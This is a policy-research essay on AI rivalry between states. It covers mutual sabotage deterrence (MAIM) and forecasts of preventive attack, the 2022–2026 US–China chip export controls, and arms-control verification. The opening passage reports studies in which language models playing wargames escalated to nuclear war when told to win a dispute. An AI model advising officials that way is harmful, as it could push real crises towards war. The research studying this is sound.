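League and Dawson got a different result from a game in which two nuclear-armed states, again played by AI, faced a crisis over a disputed border. When the players could set their own aims, they avoided war, and they did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear war followed only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie have attributed escalation by language models to training data full of writing about coercion and deterrence, but League and Dawson suggest that it may come from the goals a game sets. Their players could also write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, and League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they could not tell which difference mattered.

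The behaviour of language models could still affect real crises, because defence ministries and intelligence agencies are exploring their use as advisers. An official who asked a model how to win a dispute might get much more dangerous advice than one who asked how to end it.

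## Would a state attack or sabotage a rival's AI programme?

A government that falls behind in an AI race could damage its rival's programme, but most models of such a race only let it speed up or accept second place. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that great powers would sabotage a rival's programme before they let that rival dominate them, and that knowing this should deter any state from seeking dominance. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. If they are right, rivalry would enforce a limit on AI development that no treaty has yet achieved.

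### How the threat of sabotage is supposed to work

If one state tries to build superintelligence before anyone else, its rivals have reason to stop the project. Every other state would be in danger if the builder lost control of the system, and at the builder's mercy if it kept control. A state that expects its rivals to stop it has little reason to begin.

A rival can stop only what it can find and damage. Hendrycks and colleagues thought both would be fairly easy. To spy on most AI companies, an intelligence agency needs only an undiscovered flaw in the iPhone or in the messaging service Slack. Training also depends on large data centres, with cooling systems and power supplies that hackers can attack. And because the results of a training run are hard to predict even when everything works, developers may not realise that someone has tampered with it. The paper gives an example of how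 attacks might escalate:

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, hacking staff phones |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a trained model, degrading a training run, making chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Disabling a data centre or power plant by cyberattack, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or their power plants |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

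Hendrycks and colleagues thought physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, but doubted that a state could protect itself against them. No current defence can shield an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and push the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be exposed to hackers, disloyal staff and sabotage during construction.

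*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that governments would have to work to keep the standoff stable. They would agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. They would also build data centres far from cities and tell each other which kinds of sabotage to expect, so that nobody mistook a cyberattack for the start of a war. The threat of sabotage would give each side leverage to demand inspections, which could show that an ordinary commercial data centre was not hiding a dangerous project. The standoff is meant to buy time for such arrangements, not to last for decades.

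*Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM as a description of the current situation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) accepts that threats of sabotage may arise by default, but adds that they will be stable only if each side can see enough of the other's programme and damage it enough.

### Putting numbers on the argument

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, splits MAIM into three claims and gives a probability for each. Delaney had earlier argued, in an essay with Peter Wildeford, that mutual sabotage probably wouldn't work. The paper also draws on critics at RAND and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where David Abecassis had asked what MAIM would need to change to meet the conditions for deterrence, and on a reply by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja. For simplicity, Delaney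 assumes that the United States leads and China is the saboteur, though the same reasoning applies to any pair of rivals. Russia may have more reason to attack than China, because it has no other way to compete in AI.

| Claim | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China will attack, and delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
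| If so, the United States will back down and not risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the three figures gives about 25 per cent, which is Delaney's estimate of the chance that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months. The result is sensitive to small changes, rising to 39 per cent if each figure is ten percentage points higher and falling to 15 per cent if each is ten points lower.

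Taken at face value, the first two of these figures also imply a 42 per cent chance that Chinese attacks will delay American developers by at least six months. The United States would not back down in two-fifths of those cases, so the implied chance of a confrontation is 17 per cent. Both numbers may be too high, since Delaney also allows that the United States might not race at all if it expected an attack. They cover attacks ranging from cyberattacks to nuclear strikes, so they are not estimates of the chance of war.

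### What China would have to believe

China will attack only if its leaders fear what American superintelligence would do to them. If the American lead began to grow quickly, American companies probably couldn't keep Chinese spies from noticing. But, as Delaney points out, influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. Even good spies can report only what is happening in a laboratory, so China's leaders would still have to guess how it would affect the balance of power.

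In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that a sudden leap is coming. He expects progress to come in many small steps and to reach some fields long before others, so that no single moment gives one country complete dominance. He also writes that neither government yet thinks in MAIM's terms. In his account, American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while Chinese experts mostly see a gradual contest and do not expect a sudden strategic defeat.

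James Fearon goes further and argues that even AI far beyond human ability would not free a country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. His chapter appears in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a volume that RAND produced with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same moment, and could never rehearse the whole operation. If it involved 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9 per cent of the time, all of them would work only 37 per cent of the time. (The figures are invented, but Fearon thinks the real operation would have thousands of steps.)

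A perfect missile shield would not be enough either, because an enemy could smuggle bombs into the country the way traffickers smuggle drugs. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon concludes that a country made far richer by AI still could not conquer a nuclear-armed rival, so nobody needs to take desperate measures to stop another country from getting AI first.

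Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They suggest that speculating about whether superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them. This is a fair objection to treating Fearon's conclusion as certain, but it gives no reason to think a disarming attack is likely. A more practical problem is that Fearon's argument mainly concerns invasion and coercion. Delaney's first claim would also be true if China kept its territory and government but ceased to be a great power, and Chinese leaders might find that prospect frightening enough to act on.

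### Whether sabotage would work

In a commentary responding to *Superintelligence Strategy*, RAND's Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr argued that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also doubted that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because no obvious threshold separates acceptable AI from dangerous AI.

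The missing threshold is a serious problem for deterrence because the United States could make each training run a little larger than the last without ever doing anything that clearly called for an attack. Delaney answers that an unclear threat can still deter. Russia does not know exactly which aircraft or drone NATO would shoot down, but it would probably send more if it knew that NATO would never fire. Delaney adds that a saboteur can start small and show its limits through its actions.

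Both answers work better against a government than against a group of companies. An uncertain threat from China might deter a president who is deciding whether to launch a crash programme. But an American company that enlarges its data centres every year for commercial reasons may not consider the threat at all, and China would have to make clear to Washington that ordinary commercial growth had gone too far.

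China might also prefer to leave American developers alone. Mueller's chapter in the RAND volume describes a "fast follower" strategy, in which China lets the Americans do the expensive work of invention, steals or copies the results, and tries to put them to better use. Sabotage would then damage what China wanted to take. But Delaney notes that China has less compute, so it might fall behind even with the same models.

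Low-level sabotage is still hard to rule out because the attacker risks so little. Strong defences can deter an invasion, since a failed invasion is a disaster for the attacker. But a failed cyberattack may do the attacker almost no harm, so, as Mueller points out, a state might try one even with a tiny chance of success. Retaliation in kind is also a weak threat against a country that is behind, which might gladly lose its own data centres if the leader lost better ones. And the victim can't retaliate at all unless it can identify the attacker.

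Nobody could bomb American data centres anonymously, and destroying a large part of the American AI industry would take far more than a few small strikes. Delaney treats each step up in violence as much less likely than the last. Between states with nuclear weapons, covert sabotage therefore seems much more likely than an open attack. This also fits the history of strikes on nuclear programmes.

### After the first attack

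If an attack only delays a project, the state that was attacked must decide what to do next. Delaney expects the United States to back down, mainly on the grounds that Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world through AI. A government could also disguise a retreat by saying it was slowing down for safety. China could help by limiting its own programme, which its leaders might be willing to do if they were worried enough about superintelligence to attack.

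But the United States might not take the threats seriously, since China has issued many "final warnings" with little consequence. The United States might also move its work to protected sites or spread training across many smaller ones. Leaders who thought giving in looked weak might escalate. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr added that a country that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could prevent the attack. If so, the threat is least useful against a project close to succeeding, and a leading country that knows this has a reason to hurry.

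Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, had used similar reasoning against racing. Anyone who wants the United States to race must think that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. If that is true and states put survival first, China has strong reason to fight before it loses the race, so the assumptions that make racing attractive also make it extremely dangerous. Katzke and Futerman concluded that the two countries face a problem of trust, which cooperation might solve.

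### Stay vulnerable or become hard to hurt

Mazarr's deepest objection is to the comparison with nuclear weapons. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because each side could retaliate after any attack, so neither could gain by striking first. Under MAIM, both sides must be ready to strike first, and must decide when to do so from uncertain intelligence about each other's software. The RAND commentary warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

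The balance might also become more dangerous over time. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note that deterrence has an advantage over racing because it makes both sides slow down. But they add that better security and AI-driven surveillance may eventually make covert sabotage almost impossible. Governments could then threaten only missile strikes, and could no longer use small acts of sabotage as warnings.

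RAND researchers have proposed strategies that rely on making attacks fail. Under Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also hide, disperse and protect its data centres, watch Chinese progress closely, and keep up in AI so that it never feels desperate. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly proposes a sturdier AI industry, together with the means to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. It aims to avoid disaster whatever course the race takes and to keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it.

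Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, want data centres to remain vulnerable. If superintelligence could arrive suddenly and give its owner complete power, vulnerability lets rivals stop a project that threatens them all. If AI advances gradually, there may never be such a project, and leaving data centres exposed only invites attacks. Protection also takes years to build, and a rival that saw the United States burying its largest data centres might decide it had to act before the work was finished.

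Mueller accepts that a country can't both protect itself as fully as possible and reassure its rival by staying vulnerable. Some measures do little harm whichever aim one favours. Being able to trace a cyberattack to its source discourages covert sabotage without threatening anyone, and spare capacity makes a single attack less damaging without adding much to a country's power to attack.

### What leaders expect from AI

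*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) identifies the variables that would push a state towards preventive attack and applies them to three scenarios. It judges war unlikely in absolute terms. The risk depends mostly on what leaders believe. According to a passage quoted in the AI newsletter *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), it is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also think these changes will come quickly and whoever is first will stay ahead. The bargaining theory of war also treats this kind of shift in power as a possible cause of war.

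Burdette and Demelash also found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. This is probably because a state that already has AGI knows what it can do and may have new weapons to attack with, while a state that is behind has to guess what its rival's AGI will be able to do. Most discussions of MAIM cast China as the attacker because the United States is ahead. Given this finding, the greater danger may be that the United States builds AGI first and then attacks China to stop it from catching up.

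Clark saw a dilemma for government advisers, since telling leaders how powerful AI may become could make a preventive attack more likely, but not telling them would leave them unprepared. Mueller recommends that a country in the lead avoid exaggerating AGI's military potential. But the American government has little control over how AGI is described, because AI companies have strong reasons to make large claims when seeking investors.

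Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage, in the same volume, disagree about whether faster AI progress would reduce the danger. Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI, when governments know that something important is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. The United States and the Soviet Union went through a similar period between 1945 and 1962, with crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. In her view, a quick transition to AGI would shorten the dangerous period, and AGI could then help leaders predict how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions. Brundage thinks the speed itself is dangerous. The superpowers had years to develop ideas about deterrence and to set up ways of talking to each other. With AI, the strategic situation could change within weeks, and a government that thought it was about to lose its nuclear deterrent might feel it had to strike first.

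Kreps's argument depends on her assumption that governments can see roughly how far their rivals have got, for instance from published test results and the size of data centres. Competition makes this harder, because developers in a close race have more reason to withhold their results. In 2025, Kreps expected AGI in 15 to 30 years, whereas Brundage expected AI to do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Progress since then has been much closer to Brundage's timetable, so governments may get the speed that Kreps wanted without the openness that her argument requires.

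Leaders' actions are also inconsistent with their statements. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which is very close to the belief that Burdette and Demelash consider most dangerous. But his administration has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip sales to China, and neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded the first nuclear weapons. China also does not talk or act as if it were racing to superintelligence, at least in public.

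Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. They think this could change if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Governments have accepted a risk of nuclear war before, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. A confrontation over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, might also become a war more easily if both sides believed they were in a decisive AI race.

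### Signs that would change the forecast

An open attack on a data centre would be easy to recognise, but covert sabotage might look like an ordinary technical failure for years, so a forecaster who predicts sabotage may never learn whether it happened. Changes in the conditions that encourage an attack are easier to observe than sabotage, and the same change can make an open attack more likely and sabotage less likely, or the reverse.

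| What an observer might see | Covert sabotage | Open attack |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders act as if the first country to reach AGI will gain a decisive and lasting advantage | More likely | More likely |
| AI is speeding up AI research in one country, and its lead is growing every month | More likely | More likely |
| China stays close behind by copying American models | Less likely | Less likely |
| Developers become very good at keeping out spies and hackers | Less likely | More likely, because other methods no longer work |
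| A government starts moving its largest training runs underground | More likely | More likely until the site is finished |
| A military crisis begins over Taiwan | More likely | More likely |
| Investigators can quickly trace cyberattacks to the state responsible | Less likely | Little change |
| Both governments promise not to attack and allow inspections | Less likely | Less likely, unless inspectors find that one side is about to pull far ahead |

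## Has the dispute over AI chips followed a predictable course?

The dispute over AI chips has a detailed public record because governments have to publish trade restrictions if they want companies to obey them, whereas sabotage may stay hidden for years. The dispute began in October 2022 and is the only great-power dispute over AI that has lasted long enough to compare with forecasts made near its start.

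### Chokepoints

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued that the world's economic networks tend to run through a few hubs. A government with legal power over a hub, and with agencies able to use that power, can spy on what passes through it or cut its enemies off from it. Two of their main examples were the internet and SWIFT, the system banks use to send each other payment messages. A state that fears being cut off has a reason to find a way around the hub.

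Advanced chips fit this theory well. The American company Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines. All three depend on American technology or on governments friendly to the United States. China also has a hub, because it refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, missiles and many other products.

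An analyst applying the theory in October 2022 could have predicted that China would retaliate by restricting mineral exports and that each side would try to replace whatever the other could withhold. The analyst could not have predicted when these moves would come. It was also unclear how hard either government would press, because each use of a chokepoint gives the target more reason to escape it.

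### Four years of controls

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment | |
| July–October 2023 | Tightens the limits | Requires export licences for gallium, germanium and graphite |
| December 2024 | Adds high-speed memory and more equipment | Bans sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| January 2025 | Issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | |
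| April 2025 | Blocks sales of Nvidia's H20 | Restricts some rare earths |
| May 2025 | Says it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | |
| July 2025 | Allows the H20 again | |
| September–October 2025 | Extends its blacklist to subsidiaries (the Affiliates Rule) | Greatly widens its rare-earth controls |
| November 2025 | Suspends the Affiliates Rule | Suspends the October controls |
| January 2026 | Allows case-by-case sales of the more powerful H200 | Holds back imports of the H200 |
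| November 2026 | Restricts Chinese use of chips in overseas data centres | |

The first American controls covered chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections on its best chip and sold the result in China as the H800. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used H800s for its V3 and R1 models, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). In October 2023 the United States rewrote the limits to cover the H800. It also extended its equipment controls to 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Nvidia then designed the H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market.

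China's mineral controls sometimes had causes other than chip controls. Its April 2025 restrictions on rare earths were mainly a response to new American tariffs. That autumn, the two countries' export controls were more directly linked. On 29 September the United States began applying its export blacklist to any company at least half owned by a blacklisted one. Ten days later China widened its rare-earth controls and added new ones on lithium battery technology and some industrial diamonds, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

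Presidents Trump and Xi then agreed a truce in South Korea. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year. In exchange, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, China suspended its October controls worldwide and promised general licences for sales of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users. The two presidents did not extend the truce at their summit in Beijing in May 2026. Their governments extended it in November, days before it ran out, but only until 10 January 2027, as DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) and AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) report.

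Bargaining theory fits the truce fairly well, because each government had just learned how much the other could hurt it. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) goes further, arguing that the rare-earth controls frightened Washington into a détente over technology. China has since made retaliation easier. In April 2026 it issued regulations that combine its export controls and anti-sanctions powers, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*.

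### How often economic pressure works

The best-known figures on sanctions come from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*. In its third edition (2007), Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott, Kimberly Elliott and Barbara Oegg examined 204 episodes. They scored each one from 1 to 4 for how far the sanctioning state got what it wanted, and again from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success. By this measure, 34 per cent of episodes succeeded. The rate was 51 per cent when the aim was a modest change of policy and 31 per cent when it was to weaken the target's military potential, which is the aim closest to that of the chip controls.

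In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), Robert Pape disputed an earlier edition's figures. That edition listed 40 successes among 115 cases, or about 35 per cent, but Pape accepted only five, or about 4 per cent. Pape concluded that force had decided the outcome in 18 of the 40, the target had conceded nothing in eight, six were ordinary trade disputes, and three were impossible to judge. Elliott replied that this standard was too strict because it excluded cases where sanctions had worked alongside other pressure. Daniel Drezner later argued that both counts missed many successes, because targets that expect sanctions to hurt often give in to the threat alone.

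Depending on the coding, the truce of November 2025 could count as a success for either country or be left out as a trade dispute. As a Chinese attempt to remove the Affiliates Rule, the rare-earth controls score perhaps 3 for the result, because the United States suspended the rule but didn't repeal it, and 3 for their contribution. Multiplied, these make 9, which counts as a success. But the United States had also threatened heavy new tariffs to get rid of the rare-earth controls, and China suspended the controls.

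The chip controls are harder still to score because they make no demand that China could meet. They are meant to slow Chinese AI, and measuring their effect requires estimating how fast it would have advanced without them. A base rate of 31 or 4 per cent is a reason to doubt confident claims of success, but a weak guide to this case.

### Scoring the early forecasts

Executives whose companies sold to China were among the first to predict that it would find substitutes. In January 2023 Peter Wennink, then head of ASML, said that China would eventually develop the chipmaking machines it couldn't buy. That May Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the *Financial Times* that Chinese companies would build their own chips if they couldn't buy American ones. Both companies stood to lose sales, which is a reason to treat the predictions with caution but not to dismiss them.

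Huang's forecast has proved largely accurate. Chinese companies supplied more than 41 per cent of the AI accelerator chips shipped in China in 2025, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). In *The Lithography Loophole* (April 2026), Fedasiuk and Torres expected Chinese factories to be able to print millions of high-end chips that year for Huawei to package into AI accelerators.

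Wennink's forecast has not yet come true. The factories depend on several hundred older lithography machines, and CNAS's *Dutch Export Controls Don't Go Far Enough on China* (2026) describes Chinese manufacturers upgrading old ASML models to make 7-nanometre chips. China has partly escaped one chokepoint by relying on another further up the supply chain. The controls may not have caused the growth of Chinese chipmaking, since Beijing had been subsidising the industry for years before 2022.

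Smuggling was also foreseeable. In October 2023 Erich Grunewald and Michael Aird of IAPS wrote that AI chip smuggling into China was limited but might grow as other routes closed. In May 2025, just after the United States announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that largely removing controls on exports to other countries would allow large-scale smuggling to continue. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang told a Senate committee in December 2026 that he believed computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled into China, but maintained that the company had obeyed the law.

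Much of the evidence concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that investigators suspect of diverting chips to China. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) recounts that Megaspeed passed to a new Singaporean owner three weeks after Washington blocked sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. Megaspeed had no customers and little money at the time, but it later bought billions of dollars' worth of chips without needing a licence. McGuire thinks the most important fact is how many chips reached China, which Huang did not say in his testimony. The forecasters were right that smuggling would become a serious problem, but its severity is still unknown.

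Another forecast became testable only recently. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) warned that cutting off China's cloud access to American chips might push it to concentrate on its own capability or find access elsewhere. The United States didn't cut off that access until November 2026. China was already building its own capability by then, so any increase would be hard to attribute to the new rule.

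Officials who supported the controls also relied on a forecast. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said that the United States could no longer settle for staying a couple of generations ahead and needed as large a lead as possible. By March 2026, according to Stanford University figures quoted by Fudan University, the best American model beat the best Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent on Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences. That is a poor result if the aim was a large and growing lead, but the controls may have partly worked, since Chinese developers might otherwise have caught up completely.

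Almost none of these predictions came with a probability or a deadline, so we can't calculate a Brier score for them. For example, the claim that China will eventually build its own machines can never be proved wrong.

### Reversals

The direction of American policy was predictable for about two and a half years. Predicting that each American decision in the table would go the same way as the last would have been right all four times up to April 2025, but only two out of six times since. Ten cases are few, and another analyst might list the decisions differently, but the change is clear enough. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) still describes a long-term trend towards tighter controls, "in fits and starts". A forecaster who accepts that trend could still have little idea what would happen next month.

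Few people in 2022 or 2023 expected the United States to trade chip sales for other things. Until recently, national security took "unimpeachable priority" over selling key technology to rivals, according to Phenomenal World (2025). In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked renewed sales of the H20 chip to China to a deal on Chinese magnets. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, an improved version of a chip the 2022 controls had kept out of China. The rule that followed in January required independent testing in the United States and proof that American customers had enough supply, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Washington also charged a 25 per cent tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States.

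Sullivan called the H200 decision "nuts" and said that China's leaders "can't believe their luck", in remarks quoted by the think tank Brookings. But by the May 2026 summit, Washington had approved about ten Chinese buyers, each for up to 75,000 chips, and Beijing had not let any of the chips in. Fudan University's account says this was partly because Chinese officials feared that chips sent through the United States for testing might come back with hidden flaws, and partly because they did not want to accept Washington's authority over their supply chains. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* includes another reason from the China analyst Aidan Powers-Riggs, which is that buying the H200 would deepen China's dependence on Taiwan, because TSMC makes the chip.

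A few chips reached China later. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 by August, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). China's import licences kept most of each company's allowance outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the three months to late October, then stopped shipping them without saying why. Around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong at the time, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

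Those slow sales are weak evidence of what Chinese companies wanted, because their need for computing power was growing and their own government was holding up the imports. Weaponized interdependence can explain the government's resistance after the fact, since a state that fears a chokepoint has reason to refuse goods that pass through it. But no one could have used it in 2022 to predict that the United States would later offer the chips and China would turn most of them away.

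### Divided governments

Much of the unpredictability came from disputes within countries, which the theory treats as single players. Huang lobbied for months before the H200 decision. Anthropic opposed him, and during the May summit it published a report urging Washington to close the gaps in its controls. After the summit, Secretary of State Marco Rubio acknowledged that Trump had approved some chip sales, but said it would be "dumb" to sell China technology that it could copy and use to overtake the United States.

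China had a similar split. In the DigiChina forum, Lizzi Lee describes security hawks, who see American chips as at best a stopgap, and officials who put development first. The large AI companies want Nvidia's chips for work that Chinese chips can't yet do well. Lee proposed judging the balance between the two camps by how many H200s actually arrived. By that measure, the hawks were ahead in November 2026, though they had not won completely.

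Companies and officials also influence how Americans see the contest. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who traces the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence to "US-associated actors". If belief in the race depends partly on who promotes it, policy can change when one group loses influence, even if Chinese capabilities stay the same.

The American rule of 19 November 2026 illustrates how hard such changes are to foresee. It requires a licence for chips that will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies, wherever the data centre is. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Because of the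 risk that chips will end up in China, the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American companies.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally writes export controls, but BIS (2026) stated in its press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen that happen before. The announcement came days after press reports about Megaspeed, which may have affected its timing. A model of two rational states does not account for a scandal at a chip company or a rule drafted by a different department.

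At the December hearing, senators from both parties accused Nvidia of putting profit ahead of security. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, also asked why the government had allowed it (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). McGuire expects that by the end of 2026 Congress will pass three measures that would strengthen the controls. One is the AI Overwatch Act, which would write the ban on selling China Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips into law for at least 18 months, making it much harder for a president to trade them away.

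## When do rivals accept limits on a military technology?

Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016. Rivals could often reach the same balance of power for less money by agreeing to limit their weapons, but they rarely do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) found that the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete, because a state that means to comply can prove it by letting in the other side's inspectors. They asked why states so often refuse inspections.

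### Enough inspection, but not too much

An agreement has to give each side a good chance of catching the other cheating. But inspectors also learn things that have nothing to do with the agreement, such as where a base is poorly defended. If they learn too much, their government may prefer exploiting the information to keeping the deal. Coe and Vaynman call this tension the transparency-security trade-off.

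Inspectors' access can be pictured as a scale from 0, where they see nothing, to 1, where they can go anywhere at any time. If they could reliably catch cheating only at 0.6 or above, and the inspected country would tolerate no more than 0.4, no deal would be possible. If a better method let them reliably catch cheating at 0.3 or above, the two sides could settle on any level from 0.3 to 0.4. A method that exposed fewer secrets would also help, because the country could tolerate more access.

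How good detection must be depends on how tempting it is to cheat. Coe and Vaynman's model gives a condition for a state to refrain from arming in secret. For a state that cares almost as much about the future as about the present, the condition is

[s + c × (1 − s)] × R ≥ s × G − k

Here s is the chance that a secret programme succeeds before the other side can next respond, and c is the chance that monitors catch it if it hasn't yet succeeded. R is the reward for complying, which the state loses if the other side finds out. G is what the state would gain from the new weapon, and k is the cost of the programme. With invented figures of s = 0.2, R = 2.5, G = 10 and k = 0.5, c must be at least 50 per cent to deter cheating. If s rises to 0.25, c must be at least 73 per cent. Building a battleship took years, but training an AI model might take months, so s may be higher for AI, and limits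 on it would probably need closer monitoring.

In this model, if inspections exposed nothing of military value, the two sides could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, because they could allow more inspection. The trade-off also disappears if a government can learn enough from spies and satellites to do without inspectors.

Coe and Vaynman looked for the trade-off in three settings. One was Iraq, which had suspended its programmes to build weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing international inspectors. The inspectors wanted to see Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. In recordings that came to light later,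 Saddam and his officials discussed the danger that inspections posed to the regime. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Between the world wars, Britain blocked arms inspections to hide its weakness. Its stocks of war material had run so low that the head of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". If inspectors revealed this, France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. France would not accept limits on armies and air forces without inspections, so the disarmament talks failed. Inspection was feasible, since the victors of the First World War had closely supervised German disarmament for several years, and both Britain and France thought it had worked.

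The third setting is the Cold War. Together, these three arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That makes the trade-off important, but it doesn't show how often it was decisive. A government that dislikes a deal for other reasons can also use the risk of espionage as an excuse to reject it. During the Cold War, American negotiators sometimes proposed inspections they would not have accepted themselves, expecting the Soviet Union to refuse and take the blame.

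Rivals can agree on arms control without sharing the same aims, as the United States and the Soviet Union did several times. An analysis in War on the Rocks found that rivals can reach agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) suggests this is possible because successful agreements have served several purposes at once, including disarmament, stability and advantage over the other side. This record weakens the argument in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025) that no meaningful agreement can bridge the gap between China and Russia, which want to upset the existing order, and the United States, which wants to preserve it.

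Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that verification matters only if both sides are open to a deal. Even if better inspection makes an agreement possible, a government that expects to win the race may not want one.

### Weapons that look like civilian goods

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) attributed the difference to two features. The first is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The second is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how many other secrets inspectors will see. They classified 24 technologies this way, some of which changed category over time.

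| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: best prospects for a deal | Warships, aircraft: deals with no inspections or tightly restricted ones |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear fuel production: deals with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since about 1970: "dead zone" |

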